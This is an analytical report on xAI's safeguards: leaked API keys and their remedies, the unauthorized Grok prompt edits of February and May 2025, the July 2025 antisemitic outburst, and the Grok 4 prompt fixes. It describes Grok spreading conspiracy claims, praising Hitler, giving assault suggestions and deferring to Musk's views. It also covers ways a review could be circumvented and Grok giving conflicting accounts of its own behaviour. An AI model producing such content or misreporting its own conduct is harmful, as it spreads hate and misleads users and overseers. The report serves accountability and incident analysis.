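The last step is to search for misuse. SpaceXSI dates xAI's audit log for team administrators to 7 February 2025, a few weeks before GitGuardian found the first key. SpaceXSI's *Changelog* also describes a newer page that lists API requests with the name of the key behind each, so an investigator can compare them with what the owner remembers doing. Customers can also choose "zero data retention", which protects privacy but would make it hard to work out what a thief had asked.

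### What xAI's keys supported, and when

GitHub almost certainly could not recognize an xAI key when the employee published one. Its 14 April 2025 announcement of the detection patterns added over the previous few months does not include xAI. GitHub's *Secret Protection expands default pattern support (May 2025)* (2025), published on 20 May, lists xAI's keys among the past month's additions. The first leak had ended by then, and GitHub added the pattern at most days before it ended.

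At first GitHub had only one kind of alert for xAI's keys, probably the user alert. The other eight new entries with a single mark in that announcement had user alerts but no partner alerts in April 2026. If xAI's entry was the same, GitHub may still not have been telling xAI about leaked keys when Elez published his.

On 22 July, nine days after Elez's commit, GitHub announced that it could test whether a leaked xAI key still works (*Secret scanning adds validity checks for over 40 secret detectors*, 2025). On 5 August, it announced push protection for xAI keys (*Secret Protection expands default pattern support and adds additional validators*, 2025). The second announcement covers about two months of changes, so GitHub may already have been blocking xAI keys on 13 July, the day of Elez's commit. His push succeeded, which suggests that it wasn't, although he could have overridden a warning.

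By April 2026 GitHub listed xAI's keys as having partner alerts, user alerts, push protection and validity checks. According to a customer page that SpaceXSI last updated on 9 May 2026, the company disables any key found through GitHub's program and emails the owner. Disabling the keys is probably the most valuable of the changes, if it works as described, because shutting off a key no longer depends on the person who leaked it.

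The dates when xAI added limits on the keys themselves are less exact. xAI released its Management API in June 2025, and by February 2026 xAI's *Key Information* described permissions for individual models and endpoints. Since about the summer of 2026, customers have been able to choose models for each key in the console, the website where they manage their accounts, though that may have been a redesign of an older control. By April 2026, each key's record included an optional expiry time. SpaceXSI's release notes have no entry for the expiry time or the partnership with GitHub.

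As far as the documentation shows, xAI still offers no network restrictions for ordinary keys. But it has a field for network addresses on management keys, which are more powerful because they can create and change other keys.

xAI warns customers when they have used 80% of a monthly spending limit they set, and by default it rejects requests once prepaid credit runs out. These measures would catch a thief who ran a large job on a customer's account, but probably not one who asked a few dozen questions. An employee's internal account may not have had a bill at all.

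When an employee leaves, an administrator can list all the team's keys and see who created each one. This makes it easy to find keys the employee created, but not keys a colleague lent them. Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, has a setting that avoids this problem, recorded on 17 June in Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs release notes* (2026). The setting disables signing in with API keys and requires people to use their employer's login system, so closing an employee's account there also ends their access to Grok Build.

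### How much exposure would have remained

The table shows, one at a time, three changes xAI could have made before the leaks: making keys expire seven days after issue, revoking an exposed key as soon as somebody notifies the company, and limiting each key to two public models.

| | xAI employee's key | Elez's key |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | About 60 days; at least 60 private models | At least 1 day, end unknown; at least 52 models |
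| Expiry after 7 days | 0 to 7 days; same models | 0 to 7 days; same models |
| Revocation on notification | Less than a day after the alert; same models | Less than a day after the alert; same models |
| Two public models only | About 60 days; no private models | At least 1 day; two public models |

With a one-week expiry, the length of the exposure would have depended on the key's age when the employee published it. If xAI had issued the key that day, strangers could have used it for a full week. If it was already more than a week old, it would have expired before anyone found it. Expiry would therefore have removed at least 53 of the 60 days of exposure.

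A seven-day expiry could have prevented anywhere from none to all of the exposure of Elez's key. It would have made no difference if the key was new and xAI revoked it within the week. But if the key came from an earlier job, it would have expired about five months before he published it, because KrebsOnSecurity cites a report that he was already working at the Social Security Administration in February 2025. Cancelling his access when he left that earlier job would have had the same effect.

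Once a programmer has committed a .env file, the version-control software keeps tracking it, even if the programmer later adds its name to the ignore list. An employee who replaced an expired key in the same file and pushed again could easily have published the new key too. Weekly expiry might then have produced a series of short leaks with very little time between them.

The figure of less than a day for revocation comes from xAI's response on 30 April, when it took 12 hours to answer GitGuardian's email and a few more to shut off the key, or roughly 15 hours in total. At that pace, an alert on 2 March would have ended the first leak by 3 March, and an alert on 13 July would have ended the second by the afternoon of 14 July. Automatic revocation could have shortened both leaks to minutes.

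That assumes someone would have told xAI. GitHub had no pattern for detecting xAI's keys in March, so the notice would have had to come from GitGuardian, and someone there would have needed to spot the x.ai address and follow it up.

Shutting off a leaked key sooner reduces some harms more than others. At the documentation's example limit of 100 queries a minute, a stranger could send about 8.5 million queries in 59 days, one million in a week, 90,000 in 15 hours and 1,000 in ten minutes. A faster shutoff would matter a great deal to a rival who wanted to train an imitation of a model, but hardly at all to someone with thirty good questions for grok-spacex-2024-11-04, who could finish in the first ten minutes.

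Limiting which models a key can reach is therefore the better protection for confidential information. A limit of two public models would have been unrealistic if the employee's job involved private ones. But a key restricted to the few models the employee was working on would probably still have excluded most of the 60, perhaps including the SpaceX model.

Serving private models only on xAI's own network would have been an even stronger safeguard, because a stranger who copied either key could not have used it to reach those models. If Elez had a legitimate use for them, xAI would have had to give his network access too, so somebody would at least have had to decide whether he needed it.

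### What strict controls cost

If keys expire weekly, replacing them by hand takes a lot of work. Each key needs about 52 replacements a year, so a group with 50 keys would make about 2,600. Somebody will forget one, and a long test that starts on a key's sixth day will fail when the key expires on the seventh. Companies can automate the replacements, but the software needs a management key, and leaking that key could be worse than leaking an ordinary one.

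The French developer Mistral AI has an *API key expiration policy* that lets customers set a maximum lifetime for new keys. The policy is off by default and does not affect existing keys. Turning it on therefore won't break a running program, but it also won't set an expiry date for the old, forgotten keys that most need one.

Restricting what a key can access can slow research. A new xAI key starts with no permissions, so an engineer who tests a new version of a model every few days may need a new grant each time. Giving the key access to everything takes a minute, and the engineer may never go back to narrow it. One compromise is to give researchers broad access for a short period and require narrow keys for automated programs, whose needs change less.

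False alarms are a bigger problem for push protection, because a mistaken match stops somebody's work. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* says push protection covers only the most recent key formats it can identify with confidence, since older ones are more likely to produce false matches. So some real keys will get through.

Automatic revocation has less of this difficulty because the issuer can look up a reported string in its own records and ignore it if no such key exists. If the key is real, shutting it off may still break a product without warning. Disabling the key before deleting it lets the owner recover from a mistake, but an exposed key needs to be replaced anyway.

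## What "unauthorized" meant in February and May 2025

The main question about the prompt changes of February and May 2025, which had nothing to do with leaked keys, is whether a second person at xAI had to approve an edit before it went live. xAI's explanations were short, and "unauthorized" can describe several different failures.

### February: an instruction to ignore sources

In the week after Grok 3's release, X users found that it often criticized its owner, Elon Musk. It named him as the biggest source of misinformation on X and told some users that he and Trump deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, called the death-penalty answers a "really terrible and bad failure". xAI stopped them by adding a line to the prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

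On 23 February a user posted part of Grok's prompt, which now contained an instruction to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Trump spreading misinformation. Latin Times reproduced the post, which showed the instruction in the part of the prompt that deals with search results. The instruction excluded articles and posts rather than forbidding Grok to criticize Musk, so a user who asked about misinformation on X could have received an answer that looked well researched but left out the most critical sources.

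Babuschkin confirmed the change that day. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), he said an employee had made it because they thought it would help, without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. The remark about OpenAI explains very little, since having worked there is not an obvious reason to shield Musk from criticism. But a former OpenAI employee was convenient to blame, because Musk was feuding publicly with OpenAI's executives.

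Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should", because xAI lets users see its prompts. He had a point, since a user found the line and xAI removed it. The line probably wasn't live for long, as Grok 3 was less than a week old. But The Decoder pointed out that the system prompt also told Grok never to display the prompt. Babuschkin said this was to keep the text from appearing in replies by accident. Users could still get the prompt, but xAI did little to show it to them, and they could object only after the change had gone live.

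Reading the prompt also shows only one of the ways xAI can steer Grok. In April, The Decoder found that Grok 2 and Grok 3 no longer named Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. When someone called for more openness about the company's other methods, Babuschkin replied "Good point", according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

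### May: South Africa in unrelated threads

On Wednesday 14 May, the @grok account began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa wherever people tagged it. The phrase refers to the claim that Black South Africans are trying to exterminate the country's white population. There has never been good evidence for this, as The Atlantic's *The Day Grok Told Everyone About 'White Genocide'* (2025) explains. The claim was in the news because the Trump administration had just admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees.

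When a baseball podcast asked Grok for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then added several sentences about farm attacks and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer". Another user asked it to analyze a video of a small pig, and it discussed only South Africa. Newsday (2025) reported that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and received much the same answer.

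The most striking fault of these replies was that they had nothing to do with the question. Many called the claim "debated" or "highly controversial" rather than endorsing it, and the baseball reply added that official data showed farm murders to be part of wider crime.

The episode lasted several hours, according to *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, a column in the technology newsletter Platformer. By Wednesday afternoon the replies had stopped and most had been deleted. xAI later said the change was made at about 3:15 AM Pacific time, so the altered prompt may have been live for about half a day.

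xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then posted a statement late on Thursday. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) has a timestamp equivalent to 9:50 PM that evening in California. The explanation therefore came no more than about 42 and a half hours after the change.

In the statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, xAI described "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the "Grok response bot" on X. It said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated the company's policies and values. After what it called a thorough investigation, xAI said its existing code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to catch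 bad answers that automated systems missed. The July failure came soon after these promises.

### The Holocaust reply

On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the established figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. It attributed the number to "mainstream" sources and suggested someone might have manipulated it for political reasons. The reply also called the scale of the tragedy "undeniable", but The Independent noted that the US State Department's definition of Holocaust denial includes grossly minimizing the number of victims.

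When a user asked about this the next day, Grok replied that its skepticism was due to the unauthorized change of 14 May and that xAI had corrected it by 15 May. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) quotes this explanation from Grok, though some accounts attribute it to xAI. On 19 May, The Decoder reported that xAI had not clarified whether the skepticism and the change were connected.

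The timing makes the connection doubtful, because the replies about South Africa had stopped on Wednesday. But xAI did not say exactly when it restored the old prompt, so some of the altered text could still have been in use on Thursday. Newsday reported that the official instructions xAI put on GitHub that day told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". If those lines were already in use, the approved prompt alone might have led Grok to question the death toll.

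### Four kinds of unauthorized change

A company can call a change unauthorized after the fact in at least four situations: its rules didn't require approval, someone bypassed a required review, a reviewer approved the change without proper testing, or the company's leaders wanted the change and later disowned it.

| Case | What happened inside the company | February | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval required | Anyone with access could change the live prompt alone | Fits Babuschkin's account | Conflicts with xAI's statement that it had a review process |
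| Approval required but bypassed | The change went live without the required review | Possible, if xAI had such a rule | xAI's own account |
| Approved but poorly tested | A reviewer passed the change without learning its effects | Fits a report that review missed it | Fits the irrelevant replies, but not "circumvented" |
| Wanted by those in charge | Leaders ordered the change or let staff know they would welcome it | Babuschkin denied that Musk was involved | xAI's statement does not address this |

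These cases can overlap. An executive might ask for a change and an employee might skip the review to make it quickly.

Babuschkin's remark in February that the employee hadn't asked anyone could mean that the employee broke a rule or that no rule existed. The Decoder also reported that the change got through review unnoticed before a larger update went live. Both accounts could be true if the employee discussed the idea with nobody, then included the line among many others, and a reviewer approved them without noticing it. In that case, xAI's process had approved the change, even if the company didn't want it.

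The February prompt change looks more like the result of weak or absent review than a deliberate bypass of review. In the posts quoted in the press, Babuschkin did not accuse the employee of breaking a rule. xAI had also just used a hurried prompt edit to stop the death-penalty answers. An employee who saw Grok calling Musk a spreader of misinformation could easily have thought that another quick edit was ordinary work.

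According to xAI, the May change bypassed a review process. The company called the process "existing" but did not say how long it had existed or how somebody had got around it. xAI may therefore have introduced the process after February.

### What "circumvented" leaves open

"Circumvented" might refer to a technical bypass. Suppose xAI kept the official prompt in a code repository, and software copied each approved version to the live service. An engineer who could edit the live copy directly could have changed the prompt without review. The repository would still have contained the old prompt while @grok used the new one.

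The person might instead have used a privileged account. Companies often let a few engineers override review in an emergency, such as when a service fails at night and nobody is awake to approve the repair. Somebody with that power could have used it to make a political edit at 3:15 AM. In that case the software would have worked as designed, and the failure would have been in whom the company trusted and how it supervised them.

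The review may also have existed only as a policy, with xAI telling employees to get a colleague's approval while its software accepted changes without it. In that case, "circumvented" would mean only that someone didn't ask for approval, and the May incident would closely resemble Babuschkin's account of February.

xAI's promise to make sure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review" suggests that at least some of them could do so before. That fits all three readings, but it does mean that for somebody at xAI the review was optional in practice.

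The statement did not say that an employee made the change. Newsday and other outlets inferred this, reasonably, because the promised checks concerned employees. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* suggested that the vague wording might be hiding a change by Musk himself. An outside attacker seems unlikely, because xAI would have had good reason to mention one.

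### Who wanted the May change?

xAI's statement is the main evidence that an employee acted alone. The company could examine its own records, and it gave a precise time and admitted a failure of its own review. The explanation is also technically plausible, since a prompt edit takes only one person. The crude result suggests that few people, if any, had looked at the edit first.

But xAI was not a neutral investigator. Blaming an unnamed employee protected its leadership, and the company had given much the same explanation less than three months earlier. Even if entirely accurate, the statement shows only that the change skipped review, which an employee could have done on someone else's instructions.

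The suspicion that Musk was involved rests largely on timing. On Tuesday 13 May, he shared a video of white crosses in South Africa with a caption saying that each one represented a murdered white farmer. Users asked Grok whether this was true. According to Gizmodo, Grok replied that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race. *For One Hilarious, Terrifying Day, Elon Musk’s Chatbot Lost Its Mind* (Tufekci, 2025) reports that it also cited a large fall in attacks on farmers. The prompt change came at 3:15 AM California time the next morning. Gizmodo noted that this was early afternoon in Qatar, where Musk was about to land on a trip with Trump.

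Musk also had a record of interfering with his products. In 2023, after a Super Bowl post by President Joe Biden got 29 million impressions and Musk's got 9 million, Musk demanded changes that filled users' feeds with his posts. He had said he was removing the "woke mind virus" from Grok. A Business Insider investigation cited by The Atlantic found from internal documents and interviews that Grok's training prioritized "anti-woke" beliefs. On Thursday, Musk was again posting about the treatment of white South Africans.

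This evidence makes Musk's involvement plausible but doesn't connect him to the edit. Gizmodo conceded that it had no proof. The time in Qatar shows only that Musk was probably awake, and many people were thinking about the subject that week because of the refugees' arrival. Musk could also have ordered the change openly, so nobody would have needed to get around a review. That counts somewhat against his involvement, but a review would have shown his request to other engineers and created a record of it, which could have been a reason to avoid one.

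Leaders can also influence employees without giving an order. Gizmodo suggested that workers might have seen Grok contradict Musk and tried to make it favor him. This would explain why the February edit protected Musk's reputation and the May edit promoted one of his favorite subjects. If the edits were unrelated mistakes, some should have gone against him.

Two cases are a very small sample, however, and users of X were watching closely for signs of favoritism toward Musk. An unauthorized edit that made Grok less friendly to him, or changed its answers about an unrelated subject such as football, might have attracted much less attention. The simplest explanation is probably that staff were trying to please Musk, but nobody has produced a message or a witness to support it.

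In a third account, the episode was a botched change. Golbeck told Newsday that somebody had apparently "hard-coded" a response and made a mistake, so that it came up far more often than intended. She pointed to how similar the replies were, since a chatbot's answers normally vary more. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* quoted Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, who thought xAI was putting a block of text about South Africa in front of every user's question. He argued that training the model more carefully would have taken longer and affected only relevant questions.

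Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also suspected a change to the system prompt and said that, if he was right, xAI had not tested the change enough before using it. He allowed for other causes, such as a poor round of fine-tuning, but xAI later confirmed that the prompt had been changed.

A technical mistake explains well why Grok posted irrelevant replies under pig videos, but not why anyone wanted it to give a particular response about South Africa. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) has the same difficulty. It gives the May episode as an example of a system prompt that "inadvertently" encouraged bad behavior, but it also quotes xAI's statement that the change directed a specific political response, which means the response itself was deliberate.

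The more specific claim that the change was a "botched experiment" is weaker. Engineers normally run experiments on a private copy or a small share of traffic, and they have little reason to evade review to do so. This change appeared on a public account in the middle of a political argument. The evidence fits an intentional, badly tested edit much better, whether one person made it alone or someone more senior wanted it.

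### Why Grok's explanations are not evidence

During the incident, Grok told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address "white genocide", according to AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025). *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) quoted a similar reply from Grok on Thursday morning, before xAI had given any explanation. After xAI's statement, Grok blamed "some rogue employee".

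The model's output could not establish which was true, since nobody has suggested that its input included xAI's access records. Its input may well have included posts and articles about the incident. Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* observed that Grok had cited users' posts and media reports as evidence that somebody had tampered with it. People who then quoted Grok as confirmation were partly repeating their own suspicions.

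Grok also gave conflicting accounts of its Holocaust reply. Futurism reported that Grok described the reply to one user as "nuanced, not skeptical" and told another that it seemed to come from a programming error. When a Rolling Stone writer asked whether Musk was the rogue employee, Grok answered that this was unlikely because the boss wouldn't need to sneak around. That reasoning is sensible enough, but it isn't first-hand evidence of who made the change.

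A chatbot can sometimes reproduce its instructions accurately, as Grok did in February. That text became good evidence once Babuschkin confirmed it. In May the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to produce what it called the "verbatim" prompt. This text told the model to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real", to acknowledge the subject's complexity, and to reflect this view "even if the query is unrelated".

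The text fits the replies suspiciously well. If it is real, the irrelevant replies were intended, and the theory that a narrow instruction spread by mistake is wrong. But a model with access to the complaints on X could have made it up, and Tufekci herself warned that it might be a hallucination. It would have been more credible if several users had independently extracted the same wording, but only xAI could have confirmed whether it was real.

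### What xAI never published

xAI never released the text of the May change. The prompts it put on GitHub afterwards showed Grok's official instructions, not the altered version. Even the location of the change is slightly uncertain. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, suspected that a separate program with access to search had received the political instructions and was passing Grok a "Post Analysis" to use in its replies. His theory relied on Grok's own references to such an analysis, so it is weak evidence, but xAI's phrase "the Grok response bot's prompt" does not entirely rule it out. The main prompt could have looked normal while text from another program affected the answers.

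xAI did not name the person responsible or announce any discipline in either incident. It gave the February employee's previous employer and supposed motive, but nothing about the May editor's job, seniority or reasons. There can be good reasons not to name a junior employee in public, especially when the subject is likely to attract threats, but xAI could have withheld the name and still said whether the person was an engineer or an executive, whether anyone had asked for the change, and whether the person could still edit prompts.

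xAI's May statement came from a company account, and Musk had not acknowledged the incident when DiResta wrote *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*. DiResta contrasted his silence with Google's response in 2024, when its Gemini image generator produced images of Black Founding Fathers and Asian Nazi soldiers. The senior vice president in charge of Gemini paused the feature, explained the failure and apologized.

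xAI also published no access logs. A log of the edit could have shown which account made it, whether that account had special permissions, and whether anyone approved it. That would probably have been enough to tell a technical bypass from an ignored rule. It would not have shown whether somebody had phoned the editor first.

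## July 2025: an update with unintended effects

xAI blamed nobody for the events of July 2025. Grok's account on X spent much of a day praising Hitler and insulting Jews, and the company put this down to a software update that had brought old instructions back into use. The explanation is detailed and mostly plausible. But it leaves out an edit that xAI had made to Grok's published prompt two days earlier, and Musk himself thought the trouble went deeper than the prompt.

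### From the announcement to the apology

Musk had complained about Grok's politics for weeks. In June, after Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). He also asked people on X for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use in training. The replies included claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real, as Czopek reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025).

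On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. At 4:01 PM Pacific time on Sunday 6 July, xAI added several lines to the prompt it publishes on GitHub, according to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* (2025). The additions included instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as Grok could substantiate them.

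The update that xAI later blamed went live about 31 hours after that, at roughly 11 PM on Monday 7 July. On Tuesday Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot as "Cindy Steinberg", a name it took from an account that had mocked children killed in that week's Texas floods. It added "that surname? Every damn time", an antisemitic catchphrase. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character, and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's home and assaulting him. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), a bipartisan letter from the Senate task force, said Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission.

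xAI disabled @grok at 3:13 PM on Tuesday, about 16 hours after the update. It said it had noticed the bad replies that morning, so at least three hours passed before the shutdown. People could still talk to Grok in its private tab, according to Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. The public replies resumed more than three days later, during the night of 11–12 July, when xAI posted an apology and an explanation.

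### How old instructions returned to the prompt

The page *groks instructies* reproduces the explanation, in which xAI traced the fault to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", in the software that assembles the model's input. Some of the code there was "deprecated", meaning it still existed but was no longer supposed to be used. The update unexpectedly caused this code to append a set of old instructions.

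xAI has not published the code, but a fault of this kind can be very small. Here is an invented example:

```python
prompt = OFFICIAL_PROMPT

if USE_OLD_STYLE:
    prompt = prompt + OLD_INSTRUCTIONS
```

While `USE_OLD_STYLE` is false, the last line never runs. If an update sets the flag to true, perhaps as a side effect of another change, the model receives both sets of instructions with every request. The official prompt stays the same, so checking it won't reveal the problem.

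The old set contained eleven instructions, and several were harmless, such as replying in the language of the post and leaving out links. xAI looked for the culprits through "ablations", which means removing parts of the prompt and retesting the model to see whether the bad replies stop. It identified three "operative lines":

- Grok should "tell it like it is" and not worry about offending "politically correct" people.
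- It should work out a post's "tone, context and language" and reflect them in its reply.
- It should answer "just like a human" and be engaging, without repeating what the post already said.

None of these instructions mentions Jews or Hitler. But suppose several people in a thread are trading jokes about Jewish surnames, and one of them asks @grok for its opinion. A general rule about truth and neutrality allows many replies. The instruction to reflect the tone is much more specific, and the thread provides a tone to copy. The line about not being afraid to offend removes a reason to hold back. xAI said the combination led Grok to match earlier posts when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

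The third line may have made matters worse in a way that xAI did not discuss. A reply that fits a hateful thread without repeating it has to add something new, and the easiest addition may be a more extreme remark. Grok's replies then became part of the thread for the next user who tagged it.

### A failure of testing

xAI did not call the July update unauthorized or say that anyone had broken a rule. If its account is right, this was an ordinary change that the company tested poorly, whereas in May, by its own account, somebody had bypassed review. The checks that xAI promised after May concerned edits to the prompt. An engineer reviewing the July update might have seen only a change to some code, with none of the old instructions in view.

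xAI said it tests changes to @grok before releasing them, and that this includes trying the prompt on the range of personas found on X. However, most of the steps it described apply to connecting a new version of the model. It did not say whether the July update went through them.

In August Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, gave much the same explanation to a group of House members who had written to Musk. She blamed an "unintended update" and called the problem "a bug, plain and simple", Jewish Insider reported. She also said that xAI conducts "extensive evaluations" before any update to Grok. If xAI did so this time, the tests missed a fault that became obvious to X users within hours. They could have missed it if they used mostly polite questions, or if they gave the model the official prompt directly, without running the upstream code that added the old lines.

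The Senate task force had asked on 21 July which checks xAI had introduced after May, whether the July update had followed a different process from usual, and whether there had been any warning signs before release. Lim's letter went to a different group of lawmakers. The passages that Jewish Insider quoted or described cover the remedies, including deleting the old lines and new testing before releases, but not how the update got past the existing checks.

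### Did the published edit contribute?

xAI's explanation does not mention the line about "politically incorrect" claims that it had added on Sunday. Before the apology, NPR and others had treated that line as the likely cause. Afterwards some coverage ran the two changes together. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* described the outdated instructions as telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements, which is closer to the wording of the published line.

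The timing mostly supports xAI's account. The published line appeared about 31 hours before the upstream update, but the reported praise for Hitler dates from Tuesday, after the update. xAI also removed the line on Tuesday, but The Verge's *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise* found it still in the public prompt after the text replies had stopped, so removing it does not seem to have stopped them. xAI restored the permission a week later, which suggests that the company did not consider it dangerous by itself.

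Some of Grok's earlier behavior is harder to explain this way. On Saturday 5 July, before either change is known to have gone live, a user asked which group was putting "subversive themes" into Hollywood films. Grok named "Jewish executives", according to Fast Company's *Inside Elon Musk's Grok* (2025). In June it had called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic, eWeek reported. But one answer to a leading question is weak evidence of a change, and on the same Saturday Grok was also blaming Trump's and Musk's cuts to the weather services for flood deaths.

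xAI may also have been using the new lines before it published them. It updated its public repository by hand, as Willison (2025) noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, and Musk had announced the improved Grok two days before the lines appeared there. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, the programmer Lucas Hansen dated the change to Monday, so even the day is slightly uncertain.

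Willison also found that the "tell it like it is" instruction was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts. But another line in the old set, telling Grok to be "extremely skeptical" of mainstream authority and media, closely matches the prompt xAI published in May, so the set seems to have mixed published and unpublished text. The unpublished part may date from before May, when xAI began publishing its prompts, but xAI's own statement is the only evidence outsiders have that it was in use on 8 July.

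An experiment could separate the effects. It would run the same model on the same X threads many times, under four conditions:

| | Without the old lines | With the old lines |
|---|---|---|
| Without the "politically incorrect" line | Baseline | Effect of the old lines alone |
| With the "politically incorrect" line | Effect of the published line alone | @grok during most or all of the outburst |

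Suppose each condition produced 1,000 replies. If 2 were hateful at baseline, 5 with the published line, 100 with the old lines and 103 with both, the old lines would account for nearly all of the problem. If the two together produced 400, each change would have made the other's effect much worse. The events don't show which case is closer to the truth, because there was no clear period when @grok ran with the old lines but without the published one. There may also have been other differences, since eWeek reported several prompt updates between Sunday and Tuesday.

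The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a related test that New York Times reporters ran later. Through Grok's API, they asked it 41 political questions from the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago, using the system prompts xAI had used on different dates. With the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the 6 July prompt it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions.

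This is good evidence that the published prompts altered Grok's politics. It is much weaker evidence that they caused the praise for Hitler, because survey questions are very different from a thread full of neo-Nazis. xAI could best run the full experiment, since it has the model and probably most of the original inputs. It said it had deleted the old lines, simulated the offending threads, and confirmed that the problem was gone. But it published no counts and did not say whether the "politically incorrect" line was present in those tests.

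### Was the language model to blame?

xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Lim told the lawmakers that the company had not altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning. The company also said that no other service using Grok was affected, which fits a fault in the software for @grok alone.

This explains what changed on 7 July, but it doesn't rule out a problem with the model itself. The old instructions contained no antisemitic claims, so Grok must have got those from its training or from posts in its input. Some probably came from posts, since CBS News reported that users had noticed Grok apparently taking information from far-right troll accounts. Neo-Nazi accounts also goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust.

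Copying does not explain everything. Grok made some of the Nazi references without prompting, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). CBS News found that Grok admitted several times to misidentifying "Steinberg" but kept making antisemitic comments about her, sometimes in the same conversation.

In public comments, Musk also pointed to the model. On 9 July he said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. On 12 July, the day of the apology, he wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both left-wing answers and "mechahitler". He said he had spent several hours trying to fix this in the system prompt, but that "too much garbage" was entering through the foundation model, the general model that a company trains first and then adapts for particular products. Maginative (2025) reproduced the post, in which Musk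 also said he expected the next foundation model, V7, to be much better.

Musk's view and xAI's are compatible if the update triggered the posts and the training made Grok prone to them. The House members raised this possibility in July when they asked why an observer shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected biases in Grok's training data and weights. Lim's reply that nobody had changed the model doesn't answer them, because the biases could have been there for months. One could test this by giving several other companies' models the same instructions and threads. If most of them also praised Hitler, the instructions would be mostly to blame, but if they refused, there would be much more reason to blame Grok's training.

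The 12 July post also shows that Musk worked on the system prompt himself. He did not say whether he had edited the live version or a test copy, or whether anyone had reviewed his changes. The post makes his personal involvement in such work more plausible, but it is not evidence that he was behind the February or May edits. A group of House Democrats soon asked Defense Secretary Hegseth whether Musk could "unilaterally access, modify, or influence" the version of Grok meant for the Pentagon.

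### Correcting Grok 4 by prompt

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after it shut down @grok, and soon had two more embarrassing habits to correct. When users asked the new model for its opinion on a controversial subject, it often looked up Musk's. In one test it had to say in one word whether it supported Israel or Palestine, and it searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported. It didn't do this when someone asked about the best type of mango.

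The system prompt contained no instruction for Grok 4 to consult Musk. The Decoder cited Willison's explanation that the model could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and therefore treated his views as relevant to its own. Rewording the question to ask whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, produced a longer answer with a range of sources.

The outburst directly caused the other problem. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found a viral meme about the previous week's posts, and answered "MechaHitler".

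xAI dealt with both by editing the prompt in public. By 13 July it had added a developer's note saying that automatically adopting Musk's or xAI's public views was not the desired policy and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". On 15 July it announced more changes, and Willison linked to the edits on GitHub. One new line said that Grok's answers must come from its own analysis, not from "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Another told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and to avoid searching for them. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to that instruction, presumably because the first version hadn't worked well enough.

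These edits took a few days and left a public record, but they addressed only the behavior that users had already found. Grok 4's tendency to use Musk's opinions as a guide to its own remained in the model until xAI could retrain it. The revised prompt still included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, according to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*.

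## Controls on changes to a live system prompt

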